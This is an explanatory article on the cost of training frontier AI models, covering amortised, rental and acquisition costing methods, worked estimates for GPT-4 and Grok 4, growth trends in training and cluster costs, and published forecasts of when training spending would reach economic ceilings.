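# Training cost ceilings: how much could be spent on a single AI model

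## What a training run is and how its cost is counted

A training cost ceiling is the most that a given payer, normally a company but possibly a state, could or would spend on training a single AI model. The ceiling matters to forecasts of AI because developers have made their models more capable partly by spending more on each one. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of training the most computation-heavy models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. Spending cannot grow at that rate indefinitely, and people disagree about where it will stop. Some of the disagreement is only about which costs to count. Published figures for OpenAI's well-studied GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million depending on what is included.

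A model of this kind consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is one continuous process of fitting those parameters to data. For a language model, the software takes a stretch of text, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The work takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly GPUs (graphics processors, a market Nvidia dominates) or TPUs (Google's own design), connected in a training cluster. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the training time of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at about 90 days, against five or six days for AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model of 2012. Developers carry out many smaller runs on the way to the final training run, which produces the released model.

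Compute is the amount of calculation a training run uses. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Stanford HAI puts AlexNet at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o at an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵. The gap is almost eight orders of magnitude (OOMs), where each order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

Developers keep paying for more compute because a language model's error on text outside its training data falls steadily as training compute rises. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. The error follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by roughly the same proportion, and developers must keep multiplying the budget to repeat the improvement. The extra compute can go into more parameters or more data, and a model is compute-optimal when the balance between the two gives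 the lowest error for the compute available. Better training methods also lower the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, which is called a gain in algorithmic efficiency. But prediction error does not directly measure usefulness, and a doubling of the compute budget did not always bring the same gain in ability, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), an early study from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.

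### The formulas

Epoch AI starts from a developer who buys chips, uses them for some fixed period and then replaces them. A run should bear only the part of the purchase price that matches its part of that period:

hardware cost = (training time ÷ hardware lifetime) × number of chips × price per chip

A thousand chips at $10,000 each cost $10 million. If a run occupies them for 73 days of a two-year working life, it accounts for a tenth of that, or $1 million. Spreading a purchase over its working life in this way is amortisation, and the amortised cost of a run is its share of the hardware price plus the energy it consumes:

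energy cost = training time × number of chips × power per chip × electricity price

By one estimate, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. At 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $167,000, or about 15 per cent of the $1.1 million that Epoch AI estimated for the hardware. Cottier and colleagues refine the energy formula by multiplying the hardware's rated power by the fraction it actually draws (75 per cent for GPUs, 43 per cent for TPUs) and adding 10 to 25 per cent for cooling and power distribution.

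Someone who rents chips can skip both steps, because the rental price already includes hardware, energy and maintenance:

rental cost = training time × number of chips × rental price per chip-hour

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The cloud price of a chip-hour includes the provider's profit, so a cost estimate based on it tends to overstate what a developer pays when it uses its own hardware or has a private deal. In August 2022, Google publicly listed a 55 per cent discount on its newest TPUs for customers who committed for three years, and presumably still made a profit at that price.

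The rental formula's result is only as accurate as its inputs. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the high values gives nearly $1.2 billion. The actual cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, since all three inputs would have to be at their low values or all at their high values.

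Often nobody outside the company knows the number of chips or the length of the run, while the compute is possible to estimate from the size of the model and its data. A shortcut then serves:

hardware cost = training compute ÷ FLOP per dollar

FLOP per dollar = price-performance × utilisation × hardware lifetime in seconds

Price-performance is the calculation speed that a dollar spent on hardware buys, in FLOP per second per dollar. Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice; chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. GPT-3's V100 chips had a peak speed of about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and cost about $9,000 each, which gives 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar. At 35 per cent utilisation over two years, or 63 million seconds, a dollar buys about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. GPT-3 needed roughly 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which gives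 the cost of $1.1 million.

Another estimate for the same model was $4.6 million. Its author assumed 25 per cent utilisation instead of 35, and a rental price of $1.50 an hour instead of the 52 cents an hour that a V100 costs when its purchase price is spread over two years. These two differences explain nearly all of the fourfold gap.

Epoch AI's central values of 35 per cent utilisation and a two-year life are common. The ranges below are the Epoch AI author's subjective 90 per cent intervals, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

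| Assumption | Central value | Range | Effect on estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 35% | 10–60% | 3.5 times as high at 10%; about 0.6 times at 60% |
| Hardware lifetime | 2 years | 1–4 years | doubles at 1 year; halves at 4 |
| Price per chip | reported price | half to double | halves to doubles |
| Training compute | best estimate | half to double | halves to doubles |

Combining them, the author put the true cost between one-fifth and five times the estimate. Growth rates are more reliable than single figures, because an assumption that is wrong by the same factor every year doesn't change the growth rate.

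### GPT-4 as a worked example

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is old but remains a good example because so much information about it leaked. Developers no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of the most resource-intensive newer systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

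According to leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis and cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, or about 57 million chip-hours. The hardware's cost can be roughly estimated from parameters that Cottier and colleagues published. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. Adding the rest of the server (processors, memory, internal networking, the maker's markup) multiplies that by 1.66, and adding the network between servers multiplies it by another 1.23. The total is near $31,000 per chip, or about $770 million for 25,000 chips. The paper's own figure is $800 million. This is the acquisition cost, the full price of buying the hardware used for the run. It is a form of capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets.

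To get from there to amortised cost, Cottier and colleagues reason that chips lose value because better ones appear. They therefore base the rate of loss on the historical improvement in price-performance, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, rather than on a fixed lifetime. At that rate, a chip keeps about 72 per cent of its value after one year. By the paper's dating rules, the A100s were about a year and three quarters old when OpenAI began the run, so the cluster was worth some 57 per cent of its purchase price, or around $435 million. Over 95 days it lost about 8 per cent of that value, or about $37 million. Adding energy brings the total to roughly the $40 million that the paper reports.

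The estimate depends heavily on the depreciation method. If the same $770 million were written off evenly over two years, 95 days of use would cost $100 million. Cottier and colleagues' method gives a lower number because it leaves the chips with half their value after two years, and because it does not charge GPT-4 for the 43 per cent of their value lost before the run began. Plausible changes to the depreciation rate within that method make less difference. A rate of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year lowers costs by 15 per cent on average, and an extreme rate of 0.30 raises them by 30 per cent. The larger errors come from chip prices and chip-hours. For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90 per cent interval from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which for GPT-4 is $12 million to $160 million.

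Stanford HAI estimates that the same final run cost about $79 million at cloud prices, which implies a rental price near $1.40 per chip-hour. Across models, cloud estimates are about twice as high as amortised ones. The amortised method may underestimate costs, judging by the two models whose costs are known independently. Meta logged a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million, for OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3. The amortised estimate was $0.7 million and the cloud estimate was $1.5 million. For BLOOM, an openly developed model, the project's budget implies about $1.2 million for the final run, between an amortised estimate of under $1 million and a cloud estimate of $2 million.

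None of these figures includes experiments or salaries. When Cottier and colleagues counted all the compute used to develop GPT-4, the amortised hardware cost rose to $90 million. To estimate pay, they took the number of contributors the developers listed (284 for GPT-4), assumed that the typical contributor worked on the project a fifth of full time, and set median compensation at $330,000 a year, including equity.

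*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the research, splits the total development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra into hardware (47–67 per cent), research staff (29–49 per cent) and energy (2–6 per cent). The paper itself gives 64 per cent as the top of the hardware range. Staff costs are the least certain part. Leaving out equity lowers their share to 19–33 per cent, and the 49 per cent figure is for Gemini Ultra, which had 941 listed contributors and ran on chips that Google gets at cost. If hardware made up 47–67 per cent of GPT-4's total, the whole project cost between $135 million and $190 million, excluding data-centre buildings, the purchase of training data and interest on any loans.

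| What the figure covers | GPT-4 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Final run at cloud rental prices | $79 million | Stanford HAI |
| All development, amortised hardware only | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| All development with staff and energy | $135–190 million | arithmetic from the shares above |
| Purchase of the training cluster | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

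Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has indicated that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. That is well above the central estimates for the final run, though within their error range. It would also be consistent with a figure that included the cost of experiments or staff.

The highest and lowest rows differ by a factor of twenty, so a ceiling means little until its author names the method. Suppose a company can spend $10 billion on one model. If that is the purchase price of the cluster, the amortised cost of the run is about $500 million at GPT-4's ratio. If it is the amortised cost, the hardware costs $200 billion, which few organisations could raise. The ratio also varies between runs. A run that occupied new chips for a full year would use up about 28 per cent of their value, reducing the factor of twenty to less than four.

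The choice of costing method can even change which model ranks as more expensive. By amortised cost, GPT-4 cost $40 million and Gemini Ultra $30 million. At cloud prices, Stanford HAI puts Gemini Ultra at $192 million, well over twice the figure for GPT-4. Most of the gap comes from the assumed cost of a TPU. Google does not sell TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues put Google's cost at about $5,000 per chip, a compromise between the TPU v4's estimated manufacturing cost of roughly $2,200 and the $12,000 price of a comparable GPU.

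Amortised cost is useful for judging whether training pays for itself over the years, while acquisition cost helps show who can enter the field and how much capital is at risk, because someone must provide the whole sum before the run starts.

### Where one model ends and the next begins

All these methods work only if we can tell which computation belongs to which model. This was fairly easy in 2020 but has become harder.

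The oldest difficulty in counting training cost is how to account for experiments and failed runs. From scattered evidence, Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2. The smaller versions of GPT-3 add only 14 per cent to the compute of its final run, but that figure excludes failed runs and other tests. The BLOOM project used about 63 per cent of its compute on smaller models, and the OPT-175B team put its total compute at roughly twice that of its largest run.

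The multiple appears much larger when calculated from company accounts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of final runs with companies' total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6 per cent of the total at OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million out of $5 billion), 12.3 per cent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. The larger multiple is compatible with the smaller one because a company's research budget also pays for basic research, synthetic data and models it never releases, and there is no agreed way to divide such work among the models that benefit from it.

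DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, became the best-known case of this confusion. It reportedly cost about $6 million. Critics replied that the real development cost, including salaries, capital spending and research, was far higher, as Stanford HAI notes. Much of the disagreement is about which row of the table above to count.

Developers first pretrain a model on a large general dataset, then refine it in post-training. An increasingly important part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training process reinforces the successful ones. Generating these attempts uses chips inefficiently, so a count in FLOP understates the cost of a model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pretraining. For reinforcement learning they assume 5 to 20 per cent in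 their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, which shows how uncertain the figure is. On an H100-class chip at $2 an hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million at 25 per cent utilisation and about $56 million at 10 per cent.

Several models can also be built on one pretrained base. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and its relatives, were built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and added between 1 and 30 per cent of the base models' compute. The cost of o1 can include all of GPT-4o's pretraining or only the added compute, and the two totals differ by at least a factor of four. This ambiguity predates reasoning models. Minerva, the most expensive system in Epoch AI's 2023 data at about $3.3 million, was Google's earlier model PaLM trained further with about 8 per cent more compute. A model with a smaller final run can also cost more to develop. GPT-5's final run used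 less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks it likely that GPT-5 took more compute in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Few developers reserve their hardware for one model. An Epoch AI researcher told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have used around half of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs for three months, and that this "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company needs the same chips to serve users and run experiments. Amortised cost leaves out the revenue and research that a developer gives up during those months, though a market rental price includes some of that value.

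Cost is also harder to count when a laboratory shares or rents its chips. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories share chips with the rest of their parent companies, and Epoch AI's first guess is that each laboratory gets half. SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, rents out data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI owned little hardware in 2024 and trained its models in Microsoft's data centres, so Microsoft paid for the clusters and OpenAI paid to rent them.

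## How much the largest training runs have cost

A decade ago, the most expensive AI training run had cost less than a million dollars. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now called SpaceXAI), cost about $490 million in 2025. This is the most expensive run for which Epoch AI has published a worked estimate. Nearly all the figures in this record are outsiders' estimates.

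### How fast costs have grown

The usual figure for growth in training costs, 2.4 times a year, comes from Cottier and colleagues. From a database of 796 notable models, they kept the 276 that appeared between October 2015 and the end of 2023, then selected the 41 that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at the time of release. They matched the chips behind each model to a list of 142 historical hardware prices and calculated the amortised cost of the final training run. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against release date. It rises by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 2.4, or a doubling about every nine months.

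The paper gives a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9 for this rate. Its online summary, which covers up to 45 models, gives a 95 per cent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Both intervals are for the slope of the trend line. Individual models lie well above and below the line, which accounts for only 58 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of cost. Differences in the slope also compound into large differences in cost. If costs grow 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, a run at the start of 2027 would cost about $1.1 billion. It would cost about $560 million if they grow 2.0 times a year, and about $2.9 billion if they grow 3.1 times.

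Estimating costs from cloud rental prices hardly changes the rate, which becomes 2.5. The choice of models changes it more. When Cottier and colleagues excluded every model trained on Google's TPUs, whose costs are the least certain, the rate rose to about 3.0.

Epoch AI's 2023 study of training costs is an even clearer case of this sensitivity. It found that costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year (about 3.1 times) for all machine-learning systems, but by only 0.2 (about 1.6 times) for the largest ones. The low figure is due in large part to a few early outliers such as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind that used an extraordinary amount of compute for 2017. A single outlier can change the trend considerably. If five models are released a year apart, and each costs about 3.2 times as much as the one before, the best-fitting line rises by 0.5 orders of magnitude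 a year. If the first model had instead cost as much as the fourth, with the other four unchanged, the line would rise by only 0.2 a year.

The 2023 study's data also ended before GPT-4, which cost about twelve times as much as the most expensive system in that data. The later estimate of 2.4 times a year draws on data with much higher recent costs, so it deserves more weight as a description of the frontier.

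Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, gives a still higher growth rate for training costs, 3.5 times a year. This figure appears to refer to frontier language models since 2020, a narrower and later group than the one behind the 2.4 figure. Two other Epoch AI estimates imply a similar rate. Training compute has grown 5 times a year since 2020 and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing growth in compute by growth in compute per dollar gives growth in spending, here about 3.4 times a year. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports a similar calculation by Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, who said that costs were roughly tripling each year, with compute growing fourfold and efficiency 1.3-fold.

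Over five years, costs multiply by about 10 if they grow 1.6 times a year, by about 80 if they grow 2.4 times a year and by about 525 if they grow 3.5 times a year. A forecast of when spending will hit a ceiling therefore depends heavily on which rate the forecaster extends.

### The most expensive known run

Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. To calculate its cost, Epoch AI first estimated that xAI had used 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. It based this figure on xAI's statements about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much larger Grok 4's run was.

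Epoch AI then priced the chip-hours in two ways. At a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour, the median cost is $490 million. The median amortised cost is also $490 million. Roughly $40 million of that is for electricity, based on an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The two results agree partly because both calculations use the same figure of 246 million chip-hours. If that number is wrong, both results are wrong by the same factor, and Epoch AI says xAI's public statements are often vague. The estimates of compute and chip-hours are also somewhat hard to reconcile. To deliver 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million hours, each H100 would have to average about 57 per cent of its peak speed at the usual 16-bit precision, well above the 15 to 35 per cent that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining on a similar chip. At 35 per cent, the same compute would take about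 400 million chip-hours and cost around $800 million. xAI may have used a faster, less precise number format for part of the work, or the compute estimate may be too high.

The table compares Grok 4 with earlier models. The amortised figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra come from Cottier and colleagues. The rental figures for the earlier models come from Stanford HAI's 2025 index, as reproduced in Visual Capitalist's *Charted*.

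| Model | Developer and year | Amortised cost | Cost at rental prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | $40 million | $79 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google, 2023 | $30 million | $192 million |
| Grok-2 | xAI, 2024 | – | $107 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta, 2024 | – | $170 million |
| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | $490 million | $490 million |

The record training cost rose twelvefold between GPT-4 and Grok 4 when measured by amortised cost, or about 2.9-fold a year. When measured by rental price, the earlier record was Gemini Ultra's, and the cost rose only about 2.6-fold from there to Grok 4 over some nineteen months, or 1.8-fold a year. Recent growth could therefore be faster or slower than the long-run trend, depending on the measure.

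Nobody seems to have estimated a much higher cost for any model since Grok 4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest cost to date in Epoch AI's model database, in 2023 dollars. As of July 2026, the record was roughly ten times GPT-4's cost of $40 million, or about $400 million, which is close to the Grok 4 estimate after adjusting for inflation.

No public estimate appears to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If the record cost had kept growing at 2.4 to 3.5 times a year after Grok 4, it would have reached $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion by mid-2026, but this is an extrapolation that no one outside the companies can check. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, entries labeled "speculative" may be off by a factor of 30 in either direction, and even "confident" ones by a factor of 3.

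Training runs on the scale of GPT-4 have become common. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that probably used over 10²⁵ FLOP, and it estimated that training one on current hardware costs tens of millions of dollars.

### What the clusters cost

xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, its cluster in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus used over $7 billion of hardware as of June 2025, when it was the most expensive AI supercomputer known. The Grok 4 run cost only about 7 per cent of that, because it took up a small part of the cluster's working life.

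Epoch AI estimates that the hardware cost of leading clusters has grown by a factor of 1.9 a year since 2019. The highest cost on its list rose faster, from $200 million in June 2022 to $7 billion three years later, or by a factor of 3.3 a year, but the starting figure is probably too low. It is the reported cost of Frontier, a scientific supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. OpenAI was training GPT-4 at about that time on hardware that Cottier and colleagues value at $800 million, so the list seems to omit clusters that their owners did not publicise. Starting from $800 million instead, the cost grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year, close to the trend.

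Run costs have grown somewhat faster than cluster costs because developers have also been training for longer. Epoch AI finds the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. A run that uses a cluster costing 1.9 times as much for 1.4 times as long costs about 2.7 times as much.

Newer sites have since surpassed the original Colossus in computing power. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and capital costs of about $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. That sum is not directly comparable with the $7 billion for Colossus, which covers only computing hardware. The largest site is now Colossus 2, also in Memphis, which Epoch AI rates at 1.5 million H100-equivalents without giving a cost. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single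 site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Because chips also improve, the cost of the largest site should grow more slowly, perhaps by a factor of 2.2 a year if performance per dollar keeps rising by a factor of 1.49 a year.

These sites are now very large compared with any run that outsiders have been able to measure. If Colossus 2 matched its predecessor's efficiency, it could do the work of Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours in about a week.

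### Where the rest of the compute goes

Final training runs account for a small share of developers' compute spending. Denain and Wu found that they made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, which doesn't include the cost of serving users.

Denain and Wu had better data for MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Over twelve months, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models each company released about one quarter after the spending. Final runs made up an estimated 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's research compute spending, a comparatively high share that depends on one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo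 models, the share falls to about 12 per cent, close to those of OpenAI and Z.ai, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

Companies behind the frontier may spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy methods that the leaders have already paid to test. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably make up a larger share of computation because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

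Anthropic is the first frontier developer to disclose its accounts in a prospectus for a planned share sale, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 26, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* takes the following breakdown from it. The last two rows are the outlet's own estimates.

| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
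|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Training, research and internal use rose from about half of the total to about two-thirds, even as the number of paying customers grew rapidly. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in all of 2025.

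The published figures do not show what any single run cost. Anthropic treats its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and the $5.93 billion includes its employees' own use of Claude. If final runs took the same share of that sum as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, Anthropic's final runs in the half-year cost between $570 million and $1.3 billion in total. The fivefold rise in a year also suggests that the standstill in the public record since Grok 4 has more to do with secrecy than with a halt in spending, although the extra money could have gone to experiments or internal use.

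OpenAI's figures for 2025 are less informative because they do not separate training from serving. According to a leaked statement summarised in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, its audited costs that year were $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

### Amodei's predictions

The best-known forecasts of training costs come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In August 2023, Meyer reports, he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024, and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". In 2024 he gave slightly later dates. Cottier and colleagues cite him as expecting training runs to cost close to $1 billion that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years. He also expected $100 billion clusters to follow.

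Public evidence suggests that a single training run costing nearly $1 billion was unlikely in 2024. OpenAI spent about $500 million in total on the final runs for its released models, and Stanford HAI estimates that Meta's largest run cost $170 million. A run could have cost nearly $1 billion only if GPT-4.5 was at the very top of its estimated range, or if the run was at a company that publishes nothing about its costs, such as Google. A $10 billion run in 2025 is even less likely. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on all its research compute that year, and OpenAI had projected spending about $9 billion on its own.

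In 2026, a $1 billion training run is well within the leading companies' budgets, and one may have taken place unannounced. A $10 billion run would be much harder for them to fit in. At $2 per H100-hour, it would occupy all of Colossus 2 for about four and a half months, and it would cost more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in the first half of the year.

Amodei's forecasts are more accurate if they refer to the cost of buying the hardware. GPT-4's cluster had cost nearly $1 billion before he spoke, Colossus reached $7 billion in mid-2025, and New Carlisle has now cost several times $10 billion. Cottier and colleagues, however, took his $1 billion to mean the amortised cost of a run, and by that measure his forecast was at least a year or two early. No single site is yet known to have cost $100 billion. Anthropic has signed contracts larger than that with individual suppliers, including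 one to rent TPU capacity from the chip company Broadcom for about $161 billion, but these payments are spread over several years.

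## The argument that rising costs must soon outgrow the economy

Since 2018, several forecasters have argued that training costs cannot keep growing so fast for more than a few years. They extrapolate growth in the cost of the largest training run to find the year when a single run would cost more than anyone could pay.

The steepest trend behind these arguments comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute". OpenAI estimated the compute used for well-known AI results and found that the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Compute grew roughly tenfold a year, doubling every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

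OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit the trend, but noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". The largest runs at the time used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. At tenfold growth a year, a $5 million purchase would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years.

### The years-left formula

The cost of a run is its compute divided by the compute that a dollar buys. Suppose that compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year and price-performance by *p*. Cost then grows by *g* − *p*, and a run that costs *C* today will cost *C* × 10^((*g* − *p*)*t*) after *t* years. Setting this equal to a ceiling *L* and solving for *t* gives:

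years left = log₁₀(*L* ÷ *C*) ÷ (*g* − *p*)

A rise from $10 million to $200 billion is a factor of 20,000, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. This rise would take 4.3 years if costs grew by one order of magnitude a year, 8.6 years at half that rate and 21.5 years at a fifth of it.

The ceiling has much less influence, because only its logarithm enters the formula. Doubling it to $400 billion allows less than four more months of growth at the fastest of those rates and 18 more months at the slowest. An error in the starting cost matters as much as an error of the same proportion in the ceiling.

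Price-performance matters little when compute is growing very quickly. If *g* is 1.06, as in OpenAI's trend, raising *p* from zero to 0.15 (a doubling of compute per dollar every two years) extends the time left by 16 per cent. If *g* is only 0.45, the same change extends it by 50 per cent. If *p* equals *g*, costs don't rise, as roughly happened before 2012, when the compute used in AI grew about as fast as chips improved.

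The formula also assumes a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling grows by *c* orders of magnitude a year, the denominator becomes *g* − *p* − *c*. This makes little difference for a ceiling tied to national income, since economic growth of 3 per cent a year is only 0.013 orders of magnitude, but a large one for a company whose budget triples every year (0.48 orders of magnitude).

### Three forecasts

Carey made the calculation in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), two months after OpenAI published its trend. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including experiments. The final run alone would have cost $35 million at public cloud prices, but he assumed that Google's internal costs were about a tenth of what it charged customers.

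He used a compute doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI first gave, and assumed that compute per dollar improved tenfold every 4 to 12 years. On these assumptions, the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $200 billion, his limit for the US government, in 5 to 6 years. He set the limit for private companies at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on all their research and development in 2017. The cost would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. Even new hardware that cut the price of compute a thousandfold beyond the usual trend would add only 3 or 4 years.

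Carey combined the growth rates slightly incorrectly in a footnote. Combined correctly, they give a tenfold rise every 1.05 to 1.28 years, which shortens the government's time to between 4.5 and 5.5 years. The difference is too small to affect his conclusion.

By Carey's dates, a company should have reached $20 billion in 2022 or early 2023 if the trend had lasted. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in about 2022, had an amortised cost of $40 million, one five-hundredth of that. This is consistent with Carey's argument, because he presented his dates as the longest the trend could last and said it might stop sooner. But it contradicts the forecast that Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2018. He said the company expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing types of hardware, which would have meant a run with more than 100,000 times AlphaGo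 Zero's compute by 2023. GPT-4 used perhaps 140 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, assuming its chips ran at 35 per cent utilisation.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research institute at Georgetown University. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each) and used Google's advertised TPU rates to price one at about $450. On OpenAI's trend line, a model at the end of 2021 would have used just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. If prices stayed constant, the cost would exceed US GDP in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, this would be delayed to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027.

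They also compared the trend with the supply of chips. On that trend, by December 2025 training one model would have required every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If they had underestimated the supply tenfold, that point would have come only a year later.

June 2026 has passed, and the most expensive training run with a published estimate cost about one sixty-thousandth of US GDP. Lohn and Musser used the date to show that the trend had to break, "within two to three years at the latest", and said it might have broken already. They did not expect anyone to spend a year's GDP on a model. But their date was early even as an extrapolation, partly because they started from a point on the trend line, $450 million in 2021, rather than from the cost of a real model. Epoch AI objected in its 2023 study that almost certainly no published model had cost that much in 2021. The most expensive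 model in its own data at the end of that year was Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Nvidia and Microsoft, which cost about $3 million. Starting from $3 million moves the June 2026 date to about 2028. Also using Epoch AI's measured growth in costs, 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, moves it to about 2036, so the growth rate accounts for most of the error.

Epoch AI's forecast used a ceiling of $233 billion, or 1 per cent of US GDP in 2021. Starting from its estimate of $3.3 million for Minerva in mid-2022, costs would reach the ceiling in 2032 at the growth rate for all systems. At the rate for the largest systems, 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, they would reach it in 2047. The forecast's author also made an adjusted version, which started from $380 million in 2025, used the slower rate and had costs reaching the ceiling in 2040, with a 90 per cent interval from 2033 to 2062.

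The author chose the slower rate partly by judging which dates were believable. He first combined the two measured rates into one of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, which implied a $200 billion training run by 2035. He thought the chance of this was above 10 per cent but not above 50 per cent, so he lowered the rate. He lowered it further in deference to another forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, who expected spending growth to slow after 2025. The date of 2040 is therefore not independent evidence that spending will slow.

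| Forecast | Starting cost | Growth in cost, OOM a year | Ceiling | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, private company | $10 million, 2018 | 0.7–0.9 | $20 billion | 2022–23 |
| Carey, US government | $10 million, 2018 | 0.7–0.9 | $200 billion | 2023–24 |
| Lohn and Musser, constant prices | $450 million, end of 2021 | 1.06 | US GDP | 2026 |
| Lohn and Musser, fastest price fall | $450 million, end of 2021 | 0.91 | US GDP | 2027 |
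| Epoch AI, simple extrapolation | $3.3 million, mid-2022 | 0.49 | $233 billion | 2032 |
| Epoch AI, adjusted | $380 million, 2025 | 0.2 | $233 billion | 2040 |

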